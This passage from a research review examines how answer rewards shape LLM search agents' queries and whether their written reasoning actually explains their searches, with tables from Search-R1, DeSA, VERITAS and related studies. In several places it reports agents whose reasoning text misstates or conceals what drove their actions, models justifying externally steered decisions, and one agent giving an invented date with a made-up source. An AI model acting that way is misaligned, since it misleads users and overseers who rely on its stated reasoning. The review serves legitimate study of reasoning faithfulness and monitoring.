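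At least six of the printed trajectories open with a query that repeats all or most of the user's question, such as "whose death dramatized in a stage play helped end the death penalty in Australia". Later queries tend to be short phrases like "Britney Spears birthplace" and "Empire Distribution location", and a reader can tell what each search is for.

In its reasoning before the first query, the agent typically writes "I need to find ..." and "I'll search for it." After a result, it writes "I found out that ..." and then "Now I need to find ...". These thoughts are readable and describe the next search, but often in nearly the same words as the query, so they add little to it.

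The wording is probably this plain because it rarely affected the reward. Rephrasing a query changes the answer reward only if it retrieves different passages and those passages change the answer, and E5 works well with ordinary questions. The KL penalty can't explain much of the plain wording, because its weight was only 0.001, the same as DeepRetrieval's.

During the first 100 steps of training, the 7-billion-parameter model's output became much shorter, which Jin and colleagues attribute to the model dropping filler words. The output later grew again because the model searched more often and its measured length includes the retrieved passages. We therefore can't tell from this length whether the model's reasoning also grew.

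The trained 7-billion-parameter agent averaged 0.431 on exact match across seven question sets, compared with 0.304 for a model given the results of one ordinary search. The agent's average fell to 0.343 when Jin and colleagues stopped excluding the retrieved passages from the training updates. Without that exclusion, each correct answer also trains the model to produce the Wikipedia text retrieved before it.

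### One score for the whole run

One of the printed questions is "Curious is a women's fragrance by a singer born in what city and state?" The agent searched three times:

| Query | What the result contained |
|---|---|
| Curious fragrance information | The perfume is by Britney Spears |
| Britney Spears birthplace | Spears was born in McComb, Mississippi |
| McComb, Mississippi location | McComb is a city in Mississippi |

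The second result already contained the answer. Jin and colleagues interpret the third search as the agent checking its conclusion. But the purpose stated in the thought before that search is different. Right after writing "McComb, Mississippi", the agent wrote that it needed to find out "which city and state that is".

The final answer was correct, so in training this run would earn a single score of 1 for all three queries and all the thoughts. Suppose GRPO compares five runs for a question and only this one is correct. The average score is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so every word the model wrote in this run has an advantage of +2, including those in the unnecessary third query. Every word the model wrote in the other four runs has an advantage of −0.5, even if some of their queries were excellent.

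Search-R1's main version used PPO, which can vary the advantage within a run. Leaving the KL penalty aside, its settings amount to

advantage of a word = final score − score predicted just before that word

If the prediction is 0.3 before the first query and 0.9 before the third, a correct answer gives the first query's words about +0.7 and the third's about +0.1, so even an unnecessary query gains. If the predictions are accurate, such errors cancel out over many runs, because an unnecessary query also appears in runs that fail. But the model may never write the same query twice.

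A score of 0 is even less informative, because a run that found everything except the last fact scores the same as a run that found nothing. If all five runs in a GRPO group fail, every advantage is 0, and the model learns nothing from the differences between their searches. *ReSearch* (2025) has the same problem, since it also trains its agent with GRPO on final outcomes, without examples of reasoning to imitate. A query rewriter's reward acts much more directly on the wording, because each query gets its own score.

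### Changing the reward and the starting model

Some of the same researchers then varied the parts of this design. Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, first added a format reward:

| | Correct layout | Wrong layout |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct answer** | 1 | 1 − λ |
| **Wrong answer** | λ | 0 |

They set λ at 0.2 for models with 3 and 14 billion parameters and at 0.4 for those with 7 billion. Their published code checks that the markers come in pairs and in the right order, and skips any empty text between them. A run therefore passes even if its think blocks are empty or it sends the same query three times.

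Jin and colleagues write that the format reward consistently improves results, but their table shows an improvement in only 8 of 12 comparisons. The reward helped in five of the six with base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, and in three of the six with instruction-trained models. The largest gain, from 0.303 to 0.389, was for a small base model. Such models presumably fail many runs because their output is badly formatted.

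Next they added a retrieval reward, which gave a correctly formatted run with a wrong answer an extra 0.1 if any retrieved passage contained the right answer. Average exact match fell in three of four comparisons and rose from 0.382 to 0.385 in the fourth, and larger bonuses made the results worse. They conclude that the answer reward is enough to teach good queries. The experiment doesn't fully support this, because only failed runs could earn the bonus, and it applied to the whole run rather than to the query that had found the passage.

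The choice of starting model made a larger difference. With PPO, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model specialized in step-by-step reasoning, scored 0.344, while the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B-Base scored 0.434. With GRPO, the reasoning model's training collapsed and it scored 0.100. It rarely made a proper search call early in training, so it had few chances to learn that searching helped. Jin and colleagues attribute this to its weaker ability to follow instructions.

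### Changing the search engine

Jin and colleagues also trained the same 7-billion-parameter base model with four search engines. One returned random passages, and two were versions of E5, one with approximate matching and one with exact matching.

| Engine | Exact match | How the agent's searching changed in training |
|---|---|---|
| Random passages | 0.241 | It soon stopped searching |
| BM25 | 0.352 | It searched more and more |
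| E5, approximate | 0.379 | It settled on a moderate number of searches |
| E5, exact | 0.430 | It settled on a moderate number of searches |

One of two published examples shows how three of these agents handled the question of which member of the Hells Angels stabbed a man at a rock concert in 1969. The agent trained with E5 searched for the question almost unchanged and found the answer at once. The agent trained with BM25 wrote three queries. The second was "Hells Angel member who stabbed and beat an attendant at Altamont Free Concert", and the third only added the word "individual" at the start. Both returned the same page about the Rolling Stones. In its last thought, the agent wrongly named Ronnie Biggs as the attacker, and it then gave a different wrong answer, "Charlie ISHAM".

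The other question is about the French film *Delicatessen*. The BM25 agent wrote queries closer to keyword lists, such as "Delicatessen celebrated American animator connection", which returned a page about shops that sell cured meat. The E5 agent again used phrases from the question. Rewriters trained for BM25 and for dense retrievers differed in the same way, but two questions are very little evidence that search agents do too. Even the BM25 agent's queries were much closer to normal English than the "veggie chicken" query, with no repeated words or strings of synonyms.

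Agents also coped well with a change of engine. These are their exact-match scores on Bamboogle, a set of 125 questions that need several facts:

| Trained with | Tested with BM25 | Tested with E5, exact | Tested with Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.280 | 0.424 | 0.496 |
| E5, exact | 0.312 | 0.424 | 0.560 |

The engine used in the test mattered far more than the one used in training, and the largest gap between the two agents was eight questions. Some of the rewriters in the previous section produced queries that did far worse than the user's original question when run on another engine. The agents probably transfer better because they kept to phrases that any engine can use and can search again after a poor result.

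### Repeated words, repeated queries and repeated thoughts

Search systems can repeat themselves in three ways, and the causes and effects differ.

- **Words within a query.** ActiveQA's "state state state" is an example. With BM25, this kind of repetition can change the ranking and so earn a reward.
- **Whole queries.** A fixed search engine returns the same passages for the same query, so the agent uses up an action and learns nothing new.
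- **Reasoning text.** A repeated thought takes up space and may carry the agent into the same search again.

The Search-R1 trajectories include repeated queries and repeated thoughts. In one run, the agent had to find a film with Steve Cochran and Ray Teal. It sent "film that starred Steve Cochran and Ray Teal" twice in a row, with a different thought before each. It then tried "film directed by Sam Peckinpah that starred Steve Cochran and Ray Teal", although none of the printed results had mentioned Peckinpah, and wrongly gave him as its answer. In another run, about a book that was a finalist for an award, the agent wrote the same thought twice, word for word. The thought restated the question and ended "I need to find out which award it was finalist for".

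Researchers have measured repeated queries in search agents, but nobody seems to have counted how often agents repeat words within a query or sentences in their reasoning.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Outcome Reward*, trained agents in the Search-R1 manner, with exact match as the reward. They counted a run as deficient if the agent never searched, sent an identical query more than once, or made at least one invalid search. Invalid searches had broken markers or a meaningless query, such as a blank space or only punctuation. With the 3-billion-parameter model, 23.36% of the runs had at least one of these faults, so at most that share had repeated queries.

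Deficient runs did much worse (all figures are percentages):

| Model and type of run | Retrieved text contained the answer | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, no fault | 64.48 | 52.04 |
| 3 billion parameters, at least one fault | 43.23 | 19.78 |
| 7 billion parameters, no fault | 67.92 | 56.90 |
| 7 billion parameters, at least one fault | 37.43 | 17.4 |

These gaps don't show how much harm the faults do. A run without a search is a retrieval failure by definition. An agent is also more likely to repeat a query when the first attempt has failed, which happens more often with hard questions. The accuracy figures for the smaller model are also inconsistent. If 23.36% of its runs score 19.78 and the rest score 52.04, its overall accuracy should be about 44.5%, but Wang and colleagues report 36.0%. The same calculation for retrieval gives 59.5%, which agrees with their overall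 figure.

In most runs that never retrieved the answer, the agent sent valid queries that differed from one another. The faults described above appeared in a third of these runs with the smaller model and a fifth with the larger one.

### Training the search before the answer

Wang and colleagues' remedy, DeSA, trains the agent in two stages with GRPO. In stage 1 the reward is 1 if any passage retrieved during the run contains an accepted answer, and the agent's own answer doesn't count. In stage 2 the reward is exact match alone. These are the results for the 3-billion-parameter model, in percent:

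| Training | Deficient runs | Retrieved text contained the answer | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match only | 23.36 | 59.50 | 36.00 |
| DeSA after stage 1 | 14.60 | 62.55 | 29.2 |
| DeSA after stage 2 | 6.96 | 64.50 | 40.33 |

Nearly half of the drop in deficient runs came in stage 2, which used the same exact-match reward that left 23.36% of runs deficient when it was the only reward from the start. So an answer reward doesn't necessarily make agents search badly, but it seems to correct bad searching only when the agent already searches well enough for good searches to earn the reward.

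Stage 1 also has to stop early. After about 50 steps, exact match began to fall sharply while retrieval kept improving, because the agent was not rewarded for correct answers. When Wang and colleagues started stage 2 from a later point, the agent took much longer to recover.

They also penalized the faults directly in stage 1, subtracting 0.2 from any run that had one. After stage 1, 5.09% of runs were deficient, compared with 14.60% without the penalty. Yet the finished agent's average exact match over the seven sets was lower, at 0.347 instead of 0.363. An agent can avoid a penalty for identical queries by changing one word, as the BM25 agent did with "individual", and the new query may be no more useful than the old one.

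Single-stage training that weighted retrieval and exact match equally scored 0.350, compared with 0.336 for exact match alone. Jin and colleagues had found little benefit from a retrieval reward, but they gave it only to runs with wrong answers and tested it on base models. Wang and colleagues used instruction-trained models.

### Searches that run to dozens of queries

All of these agents could take only a few steps. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied six much larger agents that could take up to 128 turns. The agents worked on BrowseComp-Plus, a test with 830 difficult questions and a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. For each question, people had marked the documents that contain enough to work out the answer, about three on average. All six agents had the same retriever and tools.

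| Agent | Correct answers (%) | Share of marked documents found (%) | Median number of searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 38.0 | 52.0 | 33 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 52.2 | 64.2 | 30 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 55.2 | 63.0 | 19 |
| Deepseek V4 Pro | 68.6 | 75.4 | 21 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 69.2 | 78.2 | 22 |
| GLM 5.1 | 74.1 | 78.7 | 14 |

Of the six agents, the most accurate searched least and the least accurate searched most. Accuracy had a 0.99 correlation with the share of relevant documents that an agent found in its first 25 searches. Six agents are too few to give that correlation much weight, but when agents were compared on the same question, those that found the needed evidence usually answered correctly, and those that missed it almost never did.

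For five of the six agents, more than half of the errors came from runs that never found any of the marked documents. For the sixth, Kimi K2.6, 52% of errors came from runs that had found at least one. Useful documents mostly turned up early. Successful runs stopped soon afterwards, while unsuccessful ones often continued for a long time without finding anything new.

Liu and colleagues report that redundant queries were rare but a sign of failure, and that the best agents wrote far fewer of them. They describe weaker agents as issuing near-paraphrases of queries that had already failed. The identical-query rule that Wang and colleagues used would miss those. But rewording a query was often useful, so high similarity between two queries doesn't by itself mean the second was wasted.

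These results are harder to connect with the reward because Liu and colleagues tested released models as they were and grouped them by size, not by training method. The comparison shows which habits go with success in strong agents, but not whether reinforcement learning produced or removed those habits.

### Credit for a single search

A more direct way to influence queries is to score each one. *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, which has almost the same title as the DeSA paper, does this with 14,000 questions built from linked facts in Wikipedia. Each question comes with its subquestions and the passages that answer them. For example, to answer "Which dynasty did the father of Burma's 1171-1174 monarch belong to?", the agent has to identify the monarch, his father and the father's dynasty.

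Coverage is the share of subquestions whose passages the agent has found so far. A search earns the amount by which it raises coverage above its previous high. In the Burma example, one search found the passages about the monarch and the dynasty but not the one that links father and son, so it earned 2/3. A stricter version gives no credit for the dynasty until the agent has found the link, so the same search earns 1/3. A repeated search earns 0 in both versions because it adds nothing to coverage.

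The paper compares two ways of using this credit. The first adds a quarter of the total credit to the run's final score, so every word in the run shares it. The second leaves the final score alone and gives the credit only to the words of the query that earned it, after comparing that query with the other runs' queries at the same step. These are the average F1 scores for a 4-billion-parameter model on seven sets of questions:

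| Training signal | Credit shared by the whole run | Credit given to the query |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 52.64 | 54.34 |
| Coverage, with links required | 52.82 | 52.96 |

With the answer reward alone, the average was 51.25. The gain was largest on questions that need several facts, where crediting coverage to the query added 4.81 points. The researchers shuffled credits between runs and found that the benefit depended on each credit staying with the search that had earned it. On a separate set of questions, the agent trained this way found more of the evidence than the agent trained on answers alone. The two were about equally accurate when they had found the same amount, so the training had mainly improved the agent's searching rather than its reading.

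For example, suppose five runs reach their second search. Two each find the evidence for one more of the three subquestions, and the other three repeat their first query. Comparison within the group gives the successful queries a credit of about +1.10 and the repeated ones about −0.73. The paper also multiplies the credit by 0.5 and by a length factor, which we take to be 2 here, so the numbers stay the same. If four of the five runs end with a correct answer, each of those four has an ordinary advantage of about +0.45. A repeated query in one of them then has a total of about −0.28, so training makes it less likely even though the run succeeded, whereas the answer reward alone would have made it more likely.

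As with any retrieval reward, the credit doesn't depend on how a query reads. It also applies only to the query, not to the thought before it. If only one of the five runs answers correctly, each of the four failed runs has an advantage of about −0.45. If a query in a failed run found new evidence, its total is +0.65, but the thought that led to it stays at −0.45, so the same training step makes the query more likely and the thought less likely.

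## Does the reasoning before a search explain why the search was made?

In the Search-R1 runs that Jin and colleagues published, the agent usually announces a search in its thought and then writes a matching query. In *Beyond Correctness*, Xu, Wu and colleagues measured how often thought and query match in the agents Search-R1, ReSearch and DeSA. The match was close in Search-R1 and much poorer in DeSA. Even a close match doesn't show that the thought led to the query. Testing that would require changing the thought and seeing whether the query changes, and nobody seems to have published such a test on a search agent.

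### Three scores

Xu and colleagues score a run at the points where one kind of text follows another:

- **Think-Search**, the score introduced earlier, concerns whether a query follows from the thought before it.
- **Information-Think** concerns search results and the thought after them. The thought should summarise the results, combine them or draw a valid conclusion from them.
- **Think-Answer** concerns the last thought and the final answer. The thought should support the answer.

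Each score is the share of such pairs that pass, from 0 to 1.

They computed Think-Search in two ways. The first used an entailment model, which predicts whether one text follows from another, with the thought as the premise and the query as the conclusion. This stretches entailment a little, because a phrase such as "Steven Spielberg birthplace" isn't a claim and can't strictly follow from anything. The second used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to judge each pair. They prompted it to output 1 if the query was clearly based on the reasoning and 0 if it wasn't.

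Claude also judged Information-Think, but its prompt was less strict than the definition. The only criterion was whether the reasoning "considers the retrieved information", so a thought that mentions a result but gets it wrong could still pass. For Think-Answer, the entailment model compared the last thought with the answer, and a simpler check looked for the answer's exact words in that thought. The simpler check misses paraphrases and can also pass a thought that mentions the answer only to reject it.

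### What the audit found

Xu and colleagues tested the agents as released by their developers. The table gives Claude's scores on Natural Questions (NQ) and on HotpotQA, where most questions need more than one fact.

| Agent | NQ: exact match | NQ: Think-Search | NQ: Information-Think | HotpotQA: exact match | HotpotQA: Think-Search | HotpotQA: Information-Think |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1, 7B | 0.480 | 0.935 | 0.685 | 0.433 | 0.817 | 0.564 |
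| Search-R1, 7B, with format reward | 0.488 | 0.906 | 0.241 | 0.436 | 0.827 | 0.236 |
| ReSearch, 7B base | 0.396 | 0.869 | 0.707 | 0.406 | 0.808 | 0.586 |
| ReSearch, 7B instruction-trained | 0.415 | 0.808 | 0.692 | 0.435 | 0.715 | 0.567 |
| DeSA, 3B | 0.375 | 0.705 | 0.182 | 0.352 | 0.361 | 0.081 |
| DeSA, 7B | 0.468 | 0.627 | 0.255 | 0.424 | 0.256 | 0.160 |

Search-R1 is weakest at using the search results. On HotpotQA, more than 40% of the thoughts that follow a set of results fail the Information-Think test, while fewer than 20% of queries fail the Think-Search test.

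Think-Search faithfulness is high for Search-R1 and mostly high for ReSearch, but not for DeSA. Xu and colleagues write that it is high for all the agents they tested, though they mention elsewhere that DeSA scores lower than the others on almost every measure. On HotpotQA, Claude rejected about three quarters of the larger DeSA agent's queries. That agent's answers were still nearly as accurate as Search-R1's (0.424 against 0.433), so an agent can search well enough to answer these questions while its reasoning explains little about its searches.

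### Why does DeSA score so low?

Xu and colleagues print runs only from Search-R1, so the cause of DeSA's low scores is uncertain. They report that when a pair fails, the thought usually contains no reasoning about the next query, and that false or illogical reasoning is less common. They don't regard missing reasoning as unfaithful, which is a fair distinction, but the score is 0 in both cases.

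If this explanation also holds for DeSA, a reader of its runs would often see a query with no stated purpose. The text would be uninformative but not misleading. DeSA's low Information-Think scores fit this explanation, because a very short or generic thought would fail both tests.

The reward could explain the difference between the agents, since DeSA's first training stage rewarded only the retrieval of a passage with the answer, but so could the starting model or the training algorithm. The DeSA agents started from instruction-trained models and were trained with GRPO, while this version of Search-R1 started from a base model and was trained with PPO. Any difference in their prompts could also matter, because a prompt can ask for more or less reasoning before each search.

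The instruction-trained version of ReSearch also learned through GRPO, but it scored 0.715 on HotpotQA, compared with 0.256 for DeSA. So GRPO and the type of starting model are unlikely to explain the whole gap. The base version of ReSearch scored 0.808, which suggests that the starting model may explain some of the gap. Isolating the effect of the reward would require training two agents that differ only in their reward.

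DeSA's score also falls from 0.627 on NQ to 0.256 on HotpotQA. HotpotQA questions require several facts, so they usually need several searches. The first query is the easiest to match to the reasoning before it, since both can repeat the user's question. DeSA's mismatches may therefore be concentrated in the later searches. Scoring first and later queries separately would test this.

### A high score from a thought that only repeats the query

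Search-R1 trained with a format reward shows the clearest problem with Think-Search. It was about as accurate as standard Search-R1 on NQ and scored nearly as high on Think-Search, at 0.906, but it scored only 0.241 on Information-Think.

Xu and colleagues looked at the agent's runs to find out why. After reading a set of results, the agent often just restated what it was looking for, such as the name of the first winner of the Nobel Prize in Physics, without mentioning what it had just retrieved. It tended to repeat this until it ran out of searches and had to answer. In one run, its last reasoning step was that it needed to find out who won the first Nobel Prize in Physics, and it then correctly answered "Wilhelm Röntgen".

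Suppose an agent thinks that it needs to find out who won the first Nobel Prize in Physics, then searches for the winner. This pair always passes Think-Search because the query follows from the thought. But the thought only states what the query already shows, so it doesn't tell a reader why the agent is looking this up again.

The Think-Answer score measures how often the exact words of the answer appear in the last thought. On NQ, it was 3.2% for this agent, compared with 80.8% for the standard agent. Yet this agent answered 48.8% of the questions correctly. It must have used the retrieved passages, because a model trained by reinforcement learning without a search engine reached 29.7% on the same questions. The passages stay in the agent's context, so it can read the answer from them without first writing it in a thought. At least in this agent, the reasoning text does not record much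 of the work that produced the answer.

Xu and colleagues conclude that a format reward may improve accuracy but can break the consistency of the reasoning. They tested only one agent trained with this reward, so another run might turn out differently. They don't explain why the reward had this effect. Possibly any short sentence between the right markers satisfied the format, and a stock sentence was the easiest for the agent to learn.

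The size of the effect is uncertain too. In a second evaluation by Xu and colleagues, the agent with the format reward had an Information-Think score of 0.429 on NQ, up from 0.241 in the first. The standard agent still had a much higher Information-Think score when averaged over seven question sets, at 0.608 compared with 0.363. Its average Think-Search score was also higher, at 0.846 compared with 0.764.

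### Can the Think-Search score be trusted?

Xu and colleagues give two Search-R1 runs as examples of good Think-Search faithfulness, but neither is convincing. They also use the same runs to illustrate other faults.

The first question asks for the title of Louisa Goldman's husband. The agent searches for "Louisa Goldman's husband's title", and the results describe the banker Walter Sachs, a son of Samuel Sachs and Louisa Goldman. In its next thought, the agent wrongly claims that there is nothing about her husband. It announces "a different approach", a search for information about Louisa Goldman herself, but then sends exactly the same query again. Its final answer is "partner", which in the results describes her son's position.

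Someone who read only the second thought would expect a new kind of search. The query that follows is on the same topic as the thought, so a judge looking for a general connection might well accept the pair. The judge would have to compare the new query with the previous one to notice the problem, but the judge's prompt covers only the thought and the query that follows it.

In the other run, the agent has to name the genre associated with Wim Schuhmacher. It writes no thought before its second query. Before the third, it writes that he is a filmmaker known for short videos, and then searches for "It is Real Time Part. It is the same for the other genre?" The thought doesn't explain this query, which hardly makes sense. The run also shows that an agent trained with an answer reward doesn't always search in plain English.

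Xu and colleagues checked the Think-Search score by comparing their two methods. For Search-R1 on NQ, the entailment model and Claude gave the same verdict on 94.7% of the pairs. That sounds reassuring, but two methods that accept nearly everything will agree most of the time by accident. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

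Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The published kappa on NQ is 0.058 for Search-R1 and 0.029 for the version with a format reward.

Out of 1,000 pairs from the standard agent, Claude would reject 65 and the entailment model 49. If each chose its rejections at random, they would reject about 3 pairs in common and still agree on about 892 of the 1,000. Overall agreement is therefore a poor guide to the more important question of whether the two methods reject the same pairs. Xu and colleagues attribute the low kappas to this imbalance between accepted and rejected pairs.

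Imbalance can produce a low kappa, but it doesn't explain this one. If the methods agreed on 947 pairs, they must have rejected about 30 of the same pairs, ten times as many as expected by chance, and kappa would be about 0.51. A kappa of 0.058 would mean that they agreed on only about 899 pairs and rejected about 6 of the same ones. At least one of the published figures must be wrong, unless they come from different samples. The methods agree moderately well on which queries fail if the agreement figure is right, but hardly at all if the kappa is right.

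The smaller DeSA agent's score on HotpotQA depends on the method. Claude accepted 36.1% of its queries and the entailment model accepted 63.6%, and the two gave the same verdict on only 48.8% of the pairs. The kappa of 0.048 reflects real disagreement here. The larger DeSA agent's low score is more reliable because both methods rejected most of its queries.

One of the researchers labelled 100 examples for Information-Think, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same verdict on 87 of them. Xu and colleagues report no such comparison with human judgement for Think-Search, though one would help.

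### A match doesn't show a cause

Even a perfect judge could only establish that a thought and a query fit together. The model may have determined the query before it generated a thought to match, or both may come from the same source, most obviously the user's question. Search-R1 often restates the question in its first thought and then searches for it almost unchanged. The thought and query would then match even if the thought had no effect on the query.

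To test whether the thought affects the query, a researcher has to change the thought and keep everything else the same. In the made-up *Jaws* run at the start of this report, the agent writes "Now I need his birthplace" and searches for "Steven Spielberg birthplace". A researcher could stop the run after the thought, change "birthplace" to "year of birth" and let the model continue. If the model then searches for Spielberg's year of birth, the thought influences the query. If it still searches for his birthplace, the thought has little influence on the query.

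Models can write different queries after the same thought, so one comparison isn't enough. Let z be the original thought and z′ the altered one. The researcher would sample several queries after each and calculate

effect = (average difference between a query after z and a query after z′) − (average difference between two queries after z)

The share of retrieved documents that two queries don't have in common would be a sensible measure of their difference, because queries with different wording can amount to the same search. If two queries written after the original thought differ in 30% of their documents on average, and a query written after the original thought differs from one written after the altered thought in 70%, the effect of the edit is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. An effect of 0 would mean that the edit made no difference.

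Deleting the thought is a cruder test, because the model may react to text being missing rather than to the loss of its content. *Why2Speak* (2026) shows this with a model that decides whether to intervene or hold back. Cutting the reasoning short changed many of its decisions, but replacing the missing part with neutral filler of the same length changed even more. Keeping the first half of the reasoning brought decisions back towards the original ones, so the content had some influence, though less than the deletion test alone had suggested. A test on search agents would need the same kind of filler for comparison.

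Even if editing the thought changes the query, the thought may not fully explain the query. If the drug name in DeepRetrieval's thought were changed, the model might use the new name in its query and still add "Randomized Controlled Trial" by default, even though the thought gives no reason for it.

### The nearest experiments

Two studies come close to such a test without carrying it out. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) deletes one document from the results of one search in an agent's run, then replays the run from there. Everything before that point is identical, so any later change must come from the missing document. This measures the influence of the results, but the same method would work for thoughts. *Project Ariadne* (2026) alters an agent's reasoning by replacing one step with a step that contradicts it, then lets the agent continue. However, it compares the final answers, not the searches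 along the way.

The strongest evidence that agents act on their written reasoning comes from a file-handling experiment. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) used pairs of histories that differed in whether a file was now locked. Given the reasoning it had written for each history, the agent moved the locked file in 4 pairs and the unlocked file in 37. When the researchers swapped the reasoning between the two histories, the agent moved the locked file in 39 pairs and the unlocked file in 4. Changing the history while keeping the reasoning fixed altered the decision in at most two pairs.

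In that experiment, the action depended almost entirely on the text of the reasoning, even where the history contradicted it. But the task required the agent to keep track of a change, and without any reasoning it got the decisions the wrong way round, moving the locked file in 17 pairs and the unlocked one in 4. A reward should preserve useful reasoning in a case like this. A search for the youngest of five founders may be similar, but a first search that repeats the user's question needs no such reasoning, so the result may not apply to it.

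The influence can also be limited to one part of a long thought. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) removed passages from the reasoning of three models playing a board game. The models switched to another move in 32.0%, 38.8% and 60.2% of cases when the analysis of their chosen move was deleted, but in at most 1.2% when the longest analysis of a rejected move was deleted. They wrote out several moves ahead, but most of that text had almost no effect on what they played. An agent that discusses three possible searches and runs one could be tested the same way.

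Other results point in the opposite direction. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) examined whether models decide to call a tool before they start to reason. The researchers could predict the decision with high confidence from the model's internal activity before it produced any visible reasoning. They also altered that activity to push the model towards or away from a call. When this reversed the decision, the model often justified the new choice in its reasoning.

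This directly shows that text can match an action without having caused it, since the researchers knew that their own intervention had caused the change. A Think-Search judge would probably accept many of these justifications. But the experiment concerned whether to call a tool, not how to word a query. A model could decide right away to search and still use its reasoning to work out what to search for.

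Some evidence suggests that reasoning changes queries. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) compares the same system with its thinking mode on and off, and describes cases in which thinking made the search worse. The model recalled a likely answer to part of the problem and then searched to confirm it. Without thinking, it sent a neutral query and found the answer with a single search. This resembles knowledge injection and suggests that a guess can enter the search through the thought. But these are selected cases, and switching off the thinking mode changes more than the content of one thought.

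Finding out why a model made a search requires an experiment, because the model's explanation afterwards may leave out the real cause. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted a hint at the start of a model's reasoning, checked whether it changed the answer, and then asked the model why it had left something out. The hints influenced the answers, but the models' explanations didn't acknowledge this.

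*How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026) reports, under the heading "The Less Thinking, the Better Performance", that longer reasoning in the 7-billion-parameter Search-R1 goes with lower accuracy. But hard questions could cause both the long reasoning and the wrong answers, so this correlation across ordinary runs doesn't show that the reasoning did any harm.

### Agents that ignore their own doubts

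Think-Search scores only the queries an agent writes, so it has nothing to score when an agent states that it doesn't know something and then answers without searching. *Pistis Technical Report* (2026) describes such a case. Asked about a recent event, the model considered using its search tool but decided against it, listed possible dates from memory, wrote that it was unsure, and then gave an invented date with a made-up source. In another case, the search succeeded and the reasoning reached the right conclusion, but the final answer contradicted it.

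*Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents stop too early in this way. The agents work with images instead of text searches, in games, visual puzzles and simulated kitchens. In one game, the agent lifts cups to find a red cylinder. Before each action, it writes a belief line, which lists the answers it still considers possible. After lifting cups 1 and 3 out of four without finding the cylinder, it should write "Possible: cups 2, 4" and lift another cup.

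In the games and puzzles, a program can calculate the exact probability of each answer from what the agent has seen. Sin and colleagues call the evidence sufficient when the most likely answer has a probability of at least 0.95. In the kitchens, where this calculation isn't possible, the evidence is sufficient when the agent has met all the task's evidence requirements. When the evidence was insufficient and the agent's own belief line still named several answers, untrained agents gave a final answer on 3 to 68% of turns, depending on the model and the task, although the prompt told them to wait until the evidence identified the answer.

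The mismatch was almost entirely in the decision to stop searching and answer. When the belief line named a single answer and the agent then answered, its answer matched the line at least 96% of the time.

An answer reward offers little help, because a lucky guess earns as much as a well-supported answer. With this reward alone, GRPO lowered accuracy by 1.0 percentage point on average and PPO lowered it by 5.1. Sin and colleagues instead rewarded each action by comparing it with the choice of a program that knows the exact probabilities:

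reward = log(probability that the program would choose this action)

With cups 2 and 4 left, the agent gets a reward of about 0 for lifting either one. It gets −7.42 for answering "cup 4", even if the cylinder is under that cup. After this training, agents gave a final answer on only 0.1 to 2.2% of the turns described above, and their accuracy rose by 17.1 points on average.

The agents' actions came to match their belief lines much better, even though training did not reward the lines directly. The lines did not consistently become more accurate. In the games, the share that named exactly the remaining answers rose from 47.8% to 60.3% for one model and fell from 46.8% to 41.0% for another. An agent can therefore act on a belief line that is wrong, so accuracy has to be measured separately from the match between text and action.

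Rewarding the text directly was less successful. When Sin and colleagues rewarded one model only for accurate belief lines, its accuracy in the games was 24.6%, about the same as without training, and in the kitchens it fell from 34.0% to 19.7%. When they rewarded both its belief lines and its actions, the model answered on 95% of the turns where its line named one answer but the evidence still allowed several, compared with 44% when they rewarded only its actions. Its actions matched its lines more closely, but many of those lines had ruled out the alternatives too soon.

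Sin and colleagues compared the belief lines with the actions but did not edit the lines, so this study is not a causal test either. Asking untrained agents to write a belief line raised accuracy in eight of nine settings, by 3.8 points on average, so writing the line probably has some effect. To test whether the line's content affects the agent's actions, a researcher could change "Possible: cups 2, 4" to "Possible: cup 4" and see whether the agent stops lifting cups.

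## Can training keep the text informative, and at what cost?

Developers can add a reward for the reasoning text. In *Beyond Correctness*, Zhou and colleagues scored the reasoning text of existing agents, then trained an agent with this reward. Its text scored higher, but the same program scored the text during training and at the end. Its answers also became slightly more accurate. Other designs reward queries or the agent's checks on its search results, and their published results don't show whether the reasoning text improved.

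### Rewarding the use of search results

Zhou and colleagues call their method VERITAS. They kept Search-R1's main settings, with Qwen2.5-7B-Base as the starting model, and changed the reward:

R = 1.0 · R_EM + 0.05 · R_info-think + 0 · R_think-search + 0.02 · R_think-answer

R_EM is 1 if the answer is an exact match. The Information-Think term rewards thoughts that use the preceding search results, and the Think-Answer term rewards a final thought that contains the words of the answer. If both terms range from 0 to 1, a run with a wrong answer and full scores on both gets a reward of only 0.07. But when runs are equally correct, their rewards differ only in these two terms, so even small weights can shape the text. Accuracy fell when Zhou and colleagues raised either weight above 0.05.

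They set the Think-Search weight to zero because existing agents already scored well on Think-Search and because dropping the term simplified training. DeSA, however, did not score well on it.

Using a large language model to judge every thought would have been too slow and expensive, so Zhou and colleagues trained a smaller reward model to do it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet first labelled 27,000 thoughts from Search-R1 runs according to whether they used the search results. The researchers trained the reward model, a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters, on 24,000 of these labels, and it matched Claude's labels on 89.9% of the rest. One researcher also labelled 100 examples. The reward model matched 91 of those labels, and Claude matched 85.

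In early trials, rewarding the text from the start of training raised the text scores but slightly lowered accuracy. Zhou and colleagues therefore used only the answer reward for the first pass through the training questions, then gradually raised the weights on the text rewards over the next half pass.

These are the averages over seven question sets:

| Training | Exact match | Information-Think | Think-Search | Think-Answer |
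|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer reward only (Search-R1) | 0.431 | 0.608 | 0.846 | 0.808 |
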